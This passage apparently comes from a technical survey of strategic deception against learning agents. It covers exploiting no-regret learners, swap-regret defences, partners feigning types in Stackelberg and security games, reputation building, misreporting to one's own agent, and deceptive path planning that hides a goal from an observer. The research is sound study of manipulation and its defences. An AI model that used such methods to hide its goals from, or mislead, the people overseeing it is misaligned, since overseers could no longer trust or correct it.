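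Both plans repeat a cycle of three Lefts and two Rights, the same proportions as at equilibrium, so Hedge's record never shows a lasting bias. The partner gains from timing because each Right makes Hedge more likely to play Up, against which Left does better, and each Left makes it more likely to play Down, against which Right does better. The optimal plan also keeps Hedge's probabilities close to even, where each new observation changes them the most. If the partner instead best responds every round, Hedge settles near 80% Up, where its probabilities change less and the partner gains less from timing.

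A lower learning rate reduces these swings. With the rate Guo and Mu use, which falls as the match gets longer, the same cycle would gain only about 0.018 a round above equilibrium over 10,000 rounds. The total gain would still rise, from about 47 points to about 180. But a learner that is too slow takes longer to abandon poor actions. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) separate these two sources of gain for the partner. Over T rounds with learning rate η, the total gain from slow abandonment grows with 1/η, and the total gain from timing grows with ηT. With a learning rate near 1/√T, both grow only with √T.

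### Above the Stackelberg payoff in mixed-interest games

The first two steps of the argument hold in every game, so a no-regret learner averages at least its safety value in the long run, even against a deceiver. But the third step requires a zero-sum game. In other games, the partner may earn more than its Stackelberg payoff.

Deng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the partner picks Top or Bottom and the learner picks Left, Middle or Right. The payoffs below are theirs, except that 0.1 replaces a small number that they let shrink. The partner's payoff comes first.

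| Partner | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle and the partner gets −2. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's actions gives the partner more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg payoff is 0.

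Now let the partner play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500. A learner that follows the leader behaves as follows.

| Rounds | Partner | Learner | Totals at the end for Left, Middle, Right | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Middle is the best reply to Bottom from round 501 onwards. But Middle's total still includes its losses from the first half, so it only catches up with Right's as the match ends. By then the partner has earned 0.9 a round.

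The same plan works against any *mean-based* learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total has fallen well behind another's. Hedge and several other standard no-regret rules are mean-based. Hedge changes actions gradually, so the partner earns somewhat less than 900, but the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer.

The learner in the table also has no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned more. It would have earned 0 against the best announced strategy too, so the partner's 900 points didn't reduce the learner's payoff. But the learner missed the 450 points it would have earned by playing Middle in the last 450 rounds.

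### The swap-regret defence

*Swap regret* measures such missed opportunities. To calculate it, we group the rounds by the action the learner played, find the single replacement action that would have earned the most in each group, and add up the improvements. In the 450 rounds where the learner played Right, Middle would have earned 450 more. In the 550 rounds where it played Left, no replacement would have earned more. The swap regret is therefore 450, although the ordinary regret is 0.

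A learner has *no swap regret* if its average swap regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the partner does. Deng and colleagues prove that no partner can keep earning more than its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner.

1. Take the rounds in which the learner played some action b, and let x<sub>b</sub> be the partner's action frequencies in those rounds.
2. With zero swap regret, b must be a best response to x<sub>b</sub>. Otherwise, replacing b throughout those rounds would have earned more.
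3. The partner's average payoff in those rounds is therefore what it would earn by announcing x<sub>b</sub> and getting b in reply. By definition this is at most the Stackelberg payoff.
4. The partner's overall average combines the averages of these groups, so it can't exceed the Stackelberg payoff either.

Hartline explains that the plan of 500 Tops and 500 Bottoms fails against such a learner because the learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record, and a few rounds of Bottom are enough to make Middle look better. The losses that Middle would have made in the first half are in the record for Left, so they no longer matter.

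Negligible swap regret is also necessary for this protection. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a learner's swap regret doesn't become negligible, there is some game in which the partner can beat its Stackelberg payoff by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. For learners with only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough. They can swap A for B, B for A, or both at once, and the improvement from both swaps is the sum of the improvements from each, which ordinary regret already limits.

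The protection can take a long time to take effect. When the learner's actions earn it nearly the same payoff, even a small amount of regret can be worth a lot to the partner. Hartline gives a game in which the partner earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. Against Up, the learner earns 0 from Left and a small amount ε from Right. Against Down, both actions earn it 0. The Stackelberg payoff is 0 because the learner prefers Right whenever the partner might play Up. Yet if ε is 0.01, the partner can earn 0.5 a round while the learner's average swap regret is only 0.005.

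Hartline also notes that games with private information or several moves in sequence need stronger conditions than no swap regret. Poker and most bargaining have both features.

No swap regret removes only the extra gain from deception. A partner can still commit openly to a strategy that favours itself. In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, a partner who always plays hawk teaches the learner to yield, and then gets 3 a round while the learner gets 1. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a partner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) makes the same point about a player who abandons no-swap-regret learning while the other continues with it. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) states that, in the long run, a partner's best plan against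 a no-swap-regret learner is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round.

### What the partner has to compute and know

Finding the best deception can be computationally hard. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that getting within any constant factor of the optimal payoff against follow the leader is *NP-hard*, even in zero-sum games. A method that was fast on every such game could therefore be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Getting within T<sup>α</sup> points of the optimum, where T is the number of rounds, is also NP-hard for any α between 0 and 1. They leave open whether this still holds in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers that are small compared with T.

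In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove a similar result for Hedge in general two-player games, with a shortfall that grows in proportion to T. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend it to a broad class of mean-based learners and show that letting the partner randomise doesn't help. They also find that a near-optimal strategy is easy to compute in zero-sum games against a no-regret learner, because best responding to the learner's current mixed strategy earns at least the game's value each round and so comes within the learner's regret limit of the optimum. Follow the leader has no such limit, so the problem can remain hard against it.

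These results give a learner little protection because they concern near-optimal play in the hardest games, while a deceiver only needs a profitable plan. The plan of 500 Tops and 500 Bottoms takes almost no computation. With few actions, the partner can find the exact optimum by computing the best payoff for every possible set of counts. Over 1,000 rounds, there are about half a million sets for two actions, but more than 10<sup>23</sup> for ten.

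In some games the partner also needs great patience. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the partner has five actions and only one outcome gives a reward. To reach that outcome, the partner must first balance its counts exactly, which takes 12,900 rounds without reward.

Guo and Mu assume that the partner knows the learner uses Hedge, which they concede seems unrealistic. In mixed-interest games, the partner needs to know only that the learner follows cumulative payoffs, because Deng and colleagues' plan works on every mean-based learner.

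Ahmadi and colleagues consider a partner who knows only that the learner uses one of several count-based rules, each with a memory of m rounds. If the rules don't randomise, the partner can play sequences to which the rules respond differently and rule out those that don't match the learner's behaviour. This takes at most about m rounds per candidate rule, or about 50 rounds for ten rules with a memory of five.

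Rules that randomise are harder to tell apart, so the partner tests scripts instead. It prepares one script of 2m rounds for each candidate. The first m rounds fill the learner's memory, and the next m collect the payoff. The partner tries every script and gradually favours those with higher payoffs. For payoffs between 0 and 1, its total is at least half of the best possible total, minus a learning loss that grows with √(nmT), where n is the number of candidates and T is the number of rounds. With ten candidates and a memory of five, √(nmT) is about 224 for 1,000 rounds and 707 for 10,000, up to a constant factor, so the guarantee is weak in a short match. It also requires an action that gives both players a payoff of 0 and that the partner can repeat to clear the learner's memory.

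Hiding the learner's payoffs may protect it better than hiding its rule. In the game of Deng and colleagues, the partner needs the learner's payoffs to know how long Right will stay ahead of Middle. Suppose the learner's payoff from Middle against Top is −0.5, not −1. Middle then overtakes Right after 250 rounds of Bottom. A partner who keeps to the original plan earns 400 points from Right and loses 500 to Middle, so it ends 100 points down instead of 900 up as it expected. It could avoid most of that loss by stopping when it sees the learner switch to Middle.

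## Partners who pretend to be another type

Once a modeller has decided which type of partner it faces, it treats that partner accordingly. A partner that would prefer the treatment given to another type can get it by imitating that type, which is called its *feigned type*. If the partner keeps up the imitation for the whole interaction, the pretence is hard to detect because it leaves the same record as a real partner of that type.

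Partners have an incentive to pretend to be another type because the modeller treats types differently. Suppose a seller offers one unit of a good in each of two rounds. Half of all buyers value a unit at 10 and half at 4, and the seller can't tell them apart. It asks 9 in the first round. If the buyer accepts, it asks 9 again in the second. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the buyer's value is 4 and asks 4.

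A high-value buyer who pays 9 twice gains 2 in total. The same buyer gains 6 by refusing the first offer and paying 4 in the second round. High-value buyers therefore refuse, and the seller earns 4 from every buyer.

| Seller's rule | Earned from a high-value buyer | Earned from a low-value buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts, and nobody pretends | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Adapts, and high-value buyers pretend | 4 | 4 | 4 |
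| Asks 9 in both rounds | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Asks 4 in both rounds | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The seller earns more with either fixed price than by adapting to buyers who pretend. But holding the price at 9 works only if buyers believe the seller will hold it. If they do, every high-value buyer accepts in the first round, so a refusal identifies a low-value buyer, and the seller could earn another 4 by cutting the price. If buyers expect that cut, high-value buyers go back to refusing.

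### Imitation when the modeller commits

In a *Stackelberg game*, the leader openly commits to a strategy and the follower responds. Here the modeller is the leader and the partner is the follower, and the modeller needs to know the partner's payoffs to choose its best commitment. Several algorithms learn these payoffs by trying different commitments and observing the responses, assuming that the partner always gives its true best response. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) drops the requirement that the leader know anything about the game in advance, but keeps this assumption.

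*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows what can happen when the assumption fails. In its example, a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely.

| Attack | Patrol | Defender's payoff | Payoff to a type A poacher | Payoff to a type B poacher |
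|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the defender does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from attacking either area. The usual convention assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, since the leader could make that choice strictly better for the follower with a tiny change to its own strategy. The poacher therefore attacks area 1, and the defender expects 1/2. Against a known type B, the defender patrols each area half the time, and both sides expect 0.

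If poachers responded honestly, the defender could tell the types apart by spending 60% of its patrol time in area 1, because type A would attack area 1 and type B would attack area 2. But if a type A poacher attacks area 2 during this trial, the defender mistakes it for type B. The defender then divides its patrols evenly, and the poacher attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0. The defender's expected payoff from this poacher falls from 1/2 to 0. Type B gains nothing by pretending to be type A.

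The model omits the poacher's losses during the trial, on the assumption that the defender spends much less time learning a schedule than using it.

### How far a feigned type can move the modeller

The poacher could imitate only one other type. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the partner imitate any payoffs. One of their examples amounts to dividing 1 unit. The modeller commits to a share x for itself, and the partner either accepts the remaining 1 − x or takes an outside option worth α, leaving the modeller with nothing.

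If α is 0.1, the modeller keeps 0.9 and the partner accepts 0.1. But if the partner behaves as if its outside option were worth 0.99 and refuses every lower offer, the modeller learns to keep only 0.01 and the partner gets 0.99.

Birmpas and colleagues also showed that a partner can bring about an outcome in this way if and only if the outcome gives the modeller at least its safety value. An outcome here is a commitment together with the response to it.

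1. The modeller can always commit to its safe strategy, so it won't accept an outcome that pays less than the safety value.
2. For any other outcome, the partner can give the desired response to the desired commitment and the most damaging response to every other commitment. No other commitment then earns the modeller more than its safety value, so it has no reason to choose one.
3. Such extreme responses may not fit any fixed set of payoffs, which could make the modeller suspicious. However, there is always some set of payoffs that leads to the same outcome, and a computer can find it quickly.

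The modeller may find several commitments equally good and choose one the partner doesn't want. Except in special cases, the partner can prevent this by aiming for a slightly different outcome, giving up an arbitrarily small amount of utility.

Learning a partner's type therefore guarantees the modeller only its safety value, which it could have secured without learning anything. In the poaching game, the defender's safety value is about −0.0025. A type A poacher who could imitate any payoffs would get at most 1.005, barely more than the 1 it gets by imitating type B.

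Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found the same pattern in *security games*, in which a defender spreads guards over several targets. Systems that schedule protection at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard use such models. An attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into playing the defender's safe strategy. If that strategy guards every target some but not all of the time, the attacker can do this by behaving as if the game were zero-sum.

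These results assume that the partner knows the modeller's payoffs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, show that the partner doesn't need this knowledge. The partner tries different false responses, observes what the modeller commits to each time, and learns the best way to manipulate the modeller in a reasonable number of trials.

No-regret learning doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation either. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a follower that sticks to a fixed set of untruthful responses. A no-regret leader eventually learns its best action against those responses, but the follower chose the responses so that this action would suit the follower.

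### Committing to a policy in advance

The defender in the poaching game loses because it always plays what looks best against the type it has identified. It can instead commit in advance to a *policy* that sets how it will respond to each type it might identify. The poacher knows this policy when it decides which type to imitate.

The best policy in this example changes the defender's plan only slightly. The defender still patrols area 1 three quarters of the time against type A. Against type B, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so a real type B prefers to attack area 2. This lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.005 whenever it faces a type B. But a type A poacher imitating type B must now attack area 2, where its expected payoff is ½ × 1/3 − ½ × 1 = −1/3. It would get 0 by behaving honestly, so it stops pretending.

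The defender's average payoff is then 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if every poacher were honest and 0 if the defender ignores deception. The best single schedule for both types also gives 0.

The seller in the two-round sale can use the same idea by announcing that after a refusal it will ask 4 with probability 1/5 and 9 otherwise. A high-value buyer who refuses now expects to gain 1/5 × 6 + 4/5 × 1 = 2, the same as by paying 9 twice. If the seller sets the probability just below 1/5, this buyer strictly prefers to pay. The seller then earns almost 9.4 on average, a little more than by always asking 9, because it sometimes sells to low-value buyers.

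Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy that gives no type a reason to lie earns at least as much as the best single strategy for all types. This follows because using one strategy for all types also gives no type a reason to lie.

The policy against the poacher works only if the poacher keeps pretending. A type A poacher who pretended to be type B and then attacked area 1 would expect a payoff of about 1. A defender who kept watching could detect the pretence from that attack and respond, but one who had stopped learning would not notice. Gan, Xu and colleagues leave to future work the case of partners who return to their true behaviour after the learning phase.

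The best policy can also be hard to find. With n types, even guaranteeing a payoff much above 1/n of the best possible is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable if the number of types is small and fixed, or if the modeller can choose at random between several treatments for each type and wants every type to prefer honesty. This extra randomness can also raise the modeller's payoff. In an example with three types of poacher, the defender's payoff rose from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

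In one game built to show the danger of ignoring deception, a modeller that trusts its partner earns almost nothing, while one that treats both possible types alike earns 0.5. Yet in randomly generated games, a modeller that trusted deceptive partners usually earned nearly as much as it would have with honest ones. The loss from deception grew with the number of types, and was clearer when some types' interests conflicted with the modeller's more than others' did.

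The average loss was small partly because pretending sometimes helps the modeller. Gan, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader commits to one action. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too, and both get −2. If the follower pretends to be someone who prefers to return cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating, the follower cooperates to keep up the pretence, and both get −1.

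### Building a reputation by imitation

In repeated play, a partner may benefit from imitating an agent that never changes its behaviour. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains this with the *chain-store game*, in which an established firm faces a series of rivals who each decide once whether to enter its market. If a rival enters, the firm can fight, which costs both of them 1, or give way, which earns the firm 0. If the rival stays out, the firm earns more than 1.

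In the last round, the firm has nobody left to deter, so it gives way and the last rival enters. Fighting in the round before can't change that, so the firm gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so every rival enters. The economist Reinhard Selten called this result a paradox in 1978, because a rival who had seen the firm fight the first 100 entrants would hardly expect it to give way to the next.

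David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox in 1982 by adding a small prior probability that the firm is a *committed type*, which always fights. An ordinary firm can then imitate this type. Giving way would reveal that it is ordinary and lead every later rival to enter. If a rival gains 1 when the firm gives way, and the prior probability of the committed type is 1%, rivals in equilibrium stay out until roughly the last six rounds, whether there are 20 rounds or 1,000.

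*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) extended this result to many other games. A single long-lived partner faces a series of modellers, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The partner's *Stackelberg action* is the single action it would most like to commit to. The theorem requires a positive prior probability, however small, that the partner is a type that always plays this action. The partner values a payoff in the next round δ times as much as the same payoff now, so a patient partner has a δ close to 1.

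Here μ is the prior probability of the committed type, S is the partner's payoff when modellers best respond to its Stackelberg action, and L is the lowest payoff that action can give it.

1. Suppose the partner plays its Stackelberg action in every round. Choose a probability q below 1 that is high enough for any modeller who expects the action with at least that probability to best respond to it.
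2. If a modeller expects the action with a probability below q and then the partner plays it, the probability of the committed type rises by a factor of more than 1/q.
3. That probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen in at most K = log μ / log q rounds.
4. At worst, those K rounds come first. The partner's weighted average payoff per round is therefore at least (1 − δ<sup>K</sup>)L + δ<sup>K</sup>S.

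The partner can always choose to play this way, so it gets at least this much in every Nash equilibrium. As δ approaches 1, the bound approaches S.

In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, the Stackelberg action is hawk. The partner gets 3 if the modeller yields and 0 if both play hawk. The modeller yields if it thinks hawk is more likely than not, so each time it doesn't yield and then sees hawk, the probability it gives to the committed type at least doubles. If the prior is 1%, this can happen at most six times, so the partner is sure of at least 2.82 a round if δ is 0.99, but only 1.59 if δ is 0.9. If the prior is one in a million, it can happen at most 19 times, and the bound when δ is 0.99 is still 2.48.

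The modellers' forecast ends up accurate because the partner keeps playing hawk. They may still doubt that it is committed, but Wolitzky points out that the partner only has to convince them of what it will do next.

The argument relies on modellers who play only once. A modeller who expects to meet the partner again may hold out for better terms, or fear that the partner will change its behaviour as soon as the modeller gives in. If both players are equally patient, reputation can fail even when they want the same thing. In Wolitzky's example, both players get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. Some equilibria of the repeated game still leave both with almost nothing. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* proves that a possible committed type still guarantees the partner a minimum payoff against a long-lived player, but generally a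 lower one than against a series of short-lived players.

The partner also needs enough rounds to build its reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that the players' actions can end early. Play may then stop before modellers begin to respond as the partner wants, in which case the partner has given up payoffs to build a reputation it cannot use.

A reputation also may not last. If modellers see the partner's actions only through noise, one bad signal hardly affects a strong reputation, so the partner can occasionally deviate from the type it is imitating and lose little. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result showing that, under broad conditions, these deviations eventually destroy the reputation. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to payoffs measured from the start of play, with little weight on the distant future.

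### Misreporting to one's own agent

Someone who has a learning program play for them can pretend to be another type without acting the part themselves. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers users who report their payoffs to their programs, which then play each other repeatedly using no-regret rules. If a user reports false payoffs, their program behaves like the feigned type in every round. People who instruct language-model agents to bargain for them could misstate their preferences in the same way.

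One example is a variant of matching pennies. Each cell gives the row user's true payoff and then the column user's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

The row user can misreport only the 2, and the column user only the 3. In this kind of game, the long-run frequencies of the programs' actions approach the Nash equilibrium of the reported game. The payoffs below use the true numbers.

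| Row user reports | Column user reports | Frequency of Top | Frequency of Left | Row user's payoff | Column user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 (true) | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 (true) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

The row user gains by reporting a payoff of 1 for Top and Left instead of the true payoff of 2. In a mixed equilibrium, the column program must play Left just often enough to make the row program indifferent between Top and Bottom. With the lower reported payoff, the column program must play Left more often, which helps the row user, who still gets 2 from Top and Left.

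The last row of the table is the equilibrium of the game between the users, in which neither can gain by changing their report. Both users lie and get exactly what honest reports would have given them. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this holds for a class of two-action games with opposed interests.

In other games, misreporting can leave both users better or worse off. In one example, the row user's best action is the same whatever the other side does. If this user overstates the value of another action, the two programs cooperate and both users gain.

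Competition between two firms has the opposite result. Suppose the market price is 1 minus the total quantity produced, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both report honestly, each earns 1/36. If one tells its program that its cost is only 3/8, the program produces more, the rival's program cuts its output from 1/6 to 1/8, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. The rival has the same incentive to lie. At equilibrium, both report a cost of 2/5, produce too much, and earn only 1/50 each.

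## Behaviour designed to mislead goal recognition

A partner may want to hide its goal as well as its payoffs. *Goal recognition* means inferring an agent's goal from its actions so far, often without having seen the agent before. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), give the example of a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five destinations. An enemy will send an assassin once it learns which one. The enemy is the modeller, and the convoy tries to keep it uncertain of the destination for as long as possible.

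### Inferring a goal from costs

*Cost-based goal recognition* assumes that agents don't waste effort. The less an agent's observed path departs from an optimal path to a goal, the more probable that goal is. Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner developed an influential version in 2010, and later methods simplified it.

Let C(a, b) be the cost of a cheapest path from a to b. If the partner started at s, has spent c so far and is now at n, the extra cost of heading for goal g this way is

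x(g) = c + C(n, g) − C(s, g).

If all goals were equally likely at the start, the observer can give each one a weight of e<sup>−x(g)</sup> and divide by the total. A goal that fits the path perfectly has a weight of 1, while one for which the path wastes two steps has a weight of 0.14.

The amount already spent, c, is the same for every goal, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), prove that the observer needs only the starting point and the current location. The observer can therefore work out the probabilities for every location on a map in advance. But this method ignores how the partner reached the current location, even if the partner has been walking in circles.

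### Hiding a goal and showing a false one

Masters and Sardina call a step *truthful* if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other goal, and *deceptive* if it doesn't. They call hiding the real goal *dissimulation*, and every deceptive step does this. If a deceptive step makes a false goal more probable than the real one, it is also *simulation*. The *last deceptive point* is the last place on a path where the observer is still deceived. Every path has one, because the observer eventually sees the partner arrive.

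Suppose the partner moves on a grid, one square up, down, left or right at a time. It starts at (0,0), its real goal is (6,6), and there is a decoy at (0,6), straight above the start. If it goes up first, all six steps lie on shortest paths to both goals, so the observer stays at 50%. If it goes right first, the trip to the decoy becomes 2 steps longer, and after that one step the observer is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) = 88% sure of the real goal. Both routes to the real goal take 12 steps, so the partner can hide its goal without taking a longer route.

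With the real goal moved to (6,0) and the decoy still at (0,6), the first step of any shortest path reveals the goal, so the partner can mislead the observer only by taking a longer path. Two steps up are on a shortest path to the decoy but add 4 steps to the partner's path to the real goal, lengthening it from 6 to 10, so the observer becomes 1/(1 + e<sup>−4</sup>) = 98% sure of the decoy. If the partner then turns right, the decoy's probability falls to 88% at (1,2) and 50% at (2,2), and at (3,2) the observer is 88% sure of the real goal.

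The partner has fooled the observer for four steps, but at (2,2), the last deceptive point, its goal is still six steps away, as it was at the start. Masters and Sardina therefore measure a deception by *path completion*, the distance to the goal from the start minus the distance from the last deceptive point. Path completion is 6 in the first example and 0 in the second. Counting deceptive steps instead would give a partner a higher score for circling the decoy.

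A short calculation shows how close to its goal a partner can get before the observer works it out. Take a point on a cheapest path between the real goal r and a decoy d, at distance b from r and so at distance C(r, d) − b from d. The two goals are equally probable there if b − C(s, r) = C(r, d) − b − C(s, d), which gives

b = [C(r, d) + C(s, r) − C(s, d)] / 2.

If there are several decoys, the smallest b applies, and every step closer to the goal than that distance is truthful. In both grid examples, b is 6.

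Masters and Sardina tested four ways of using this result on 50 problems set on maps from computer games, each with three extra candidate goals. The percentages below show the share of paths that were deceptive at different points before the radius b, past which deception is impossible.

| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
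| To a decoy, then to the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| To the tipping point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding all truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last route deceived the observer all the way and was only 15% longer than the shortest path, while visiting the decoy first made the route 74% longer. However, the partner planned these routes using the observer's formula, so the perfect scores show only what a partner can do when it knows how the observer reasons. Masters and Sardina note that a person who saw the partner reach a decoy and keep going would rule that decoy out at once, whereas an observer using the formula would go on favouring it until the tipping point.

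### Plans that fit several goals, and plans that give the goal away

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, consider an observer that sees only some features of each action and keeps a list of all the situations that fit what it has seen. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the real goal and, when it ends, the situations on the list still allow at least k candidate goals. The partner can therefore hide its goal even after achieving it, unlike a traveller whose arrival is visible.

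In one example, a gripper stacks four blocks, and the observer can tell what kind of move it makes but not which block it moves. Putting block A on block B takes six actions. A plan that leaves three goals possible takes twelve, including picking up blocks and putting them straight back down.

A cooperative partner, by contrast, wants its goal to be recognised. A *j-legible* plan leaves at most j goals possible, so that a teammate can work out what the partner is doing without being told. On the first grid, a cooperative partner would go right first, which would not make its route any longer. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of plan with a robot adding sugar to a cup while a person watched. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracted the person by asking them to stir, then poured from an unlabelled container, so the person could not tell whether it was sugar or salt. To make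 the ingredient clear, the robot asked the person to pass the labelled sugar and poured from that.

Legible plans can be harder to find than ambiguous ones. In tests with block-stacking problems, finding a plan that left at least five goals possible took 32 seconds on average, while finding one that left at most three took 204 seconds. No legible plan existed for three of the 15 problems. In a set of storage problems, though, legible plans were quicker to find.

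Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the observer not knowing how the partner computes its plans. An observer with the same planning program could run it for each candidate goal and see which goal produces the observed actions. To prevent this, they suggest adding random noise to the program's choices.

*Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) also goes beyond movement on a map, presenting methods and measures of deception for planning problems in general.

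### Learning to deceive, and people who had been warned

These planners need an explicit model of the partner's surroundings, whereas in *reinforcement learning* an agent learns from rewards how much each action is worth in each situation. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses such learned values to hide a goal in two ways. The *ambiguity model* is limited to actions that make progress towards the real goal. It selects the one that leaves a cost-based observer least certain, and drops decoys that have become implausible. The *irrationality model* balances progress against behaviour that suits none of the goals.

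They tested both on 40 navigation maps and 10 Pac-Man maps. They measured deception as the probability of the most likely false goal minus that of the real goal, averaged along the path. The score was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model, and −0.13 and −0.009 for a weaker and a stronger version of the irrationality model. All four scores are negative, so on average the observer still favoured the real goal. The stronger irrationality model made the two probabilities almost equal on average, but in some cases its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones.

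Liu and colleagues then showed partial paths to 69 people, after warning them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random. People were less accurate than the algorithm overall, even about the honest agent, and early on they tended to think a false destination was more likely than the honest agent's real one. The researchers suggest that people mistook the honest agent's direct approach for a bluff. But everyone had received the warning, so the experiment can't separate the warning's effect from the difficulty of judging distances by eye.

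### When the observer expects deception

Most of this work assumes a *naive* observer, one who doesn't expect the partner to mislead it. Masters and Sardina describe this as a simplification that is reasonable for a first or only encounter. The assumption is weak in other cases, because an observer with a reason to infer a secret goal usually knows that the partner has a reason to hide it.

One response is to trust the inference less when the partner behaves oddly. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that Ramirez and Geffner's formula can instead assign a goal more confidence as the partner wastes more effort. On one zigzag path, it gave one goal a probability of 98% and, further along, gave another over 99%. The corresponding probabilities under their alternative were 63% and 60%. For each goal, the alternative divides the cost of the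 lowest-cost path by the cost of the lowest-cost path that includes the observed steps. It raises the highest of these ratios to a chosen power γ, then multiplies each goal's extra cost by the result before computing the weights.

This adjustment makes the observer cautious about behaviour that suits no goal, but a good decoy run suits a goal perfectly. In the second grid example, the ratio for the decoy after two steps up is 6/6 = 1, so the adjustment has no effect during the deception and the observer is still 98% sure of the decoy. Afterwards, the adjustment makes the observer slower to recognise the real goal. When the partner has turned and reached (3,2), the best ratio is 6/10, and with γ = 2 the observer is only 67% sure of the real goal, compared with 88% under the simple rule.

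An observer who knows the partner's tendencies can correct for them. Suppose the partner on the second grid is equally likely to be going to (6,0) or (0,6), and the observer must post one guard after the second step and can't move it afterwards.

| Partner's first two steps | Average path length | Naive observer guards the right goal | Observer who knows the partner's plan guards the right goal |
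|---|---|---|---|
| Towards its goal | 6 | Always | Always |
| Towards the other goal | 10 | Never | Always |
| One or the other, by coin toss | 8 | Half the time | Half the time |

If a partner always starts in the wrong direction, an observer who knows this can infer its goal, and the four extra steps gain the partner nothing. Choosing the first direction by coin toss works whether or not the observer knows the plan, because the first two steps give no information about the goal. Against an observer who knows the plan, the coin toss is worth the longer path if being caught is worse for the partner than walking four extra steps.

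On the first grid, the partner doesn't need to randomise. If everyone going to (6,6) goes up first, knowing this doesn't help the observer, because anyone going to (0,6) takes the same six steps. For an observer who doesn't know this, better statistics can even make the inference worse. There are 924 shortest paths to (6,6) but only one to (0,6), so an observer who expects partners to choose at random among the shortest paths to their goal would be 99.9% sure, after six steps up, that the partner was going to the decoy at (0,6).

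Masters and Sardina describe a 2005 experiment by Philip Root and colleagues that used this kind of hiding. Drones scouted the road that ground forces would take but also flew over every other road that could carry military traffic, so the defender watching them saw several equally likely routes.

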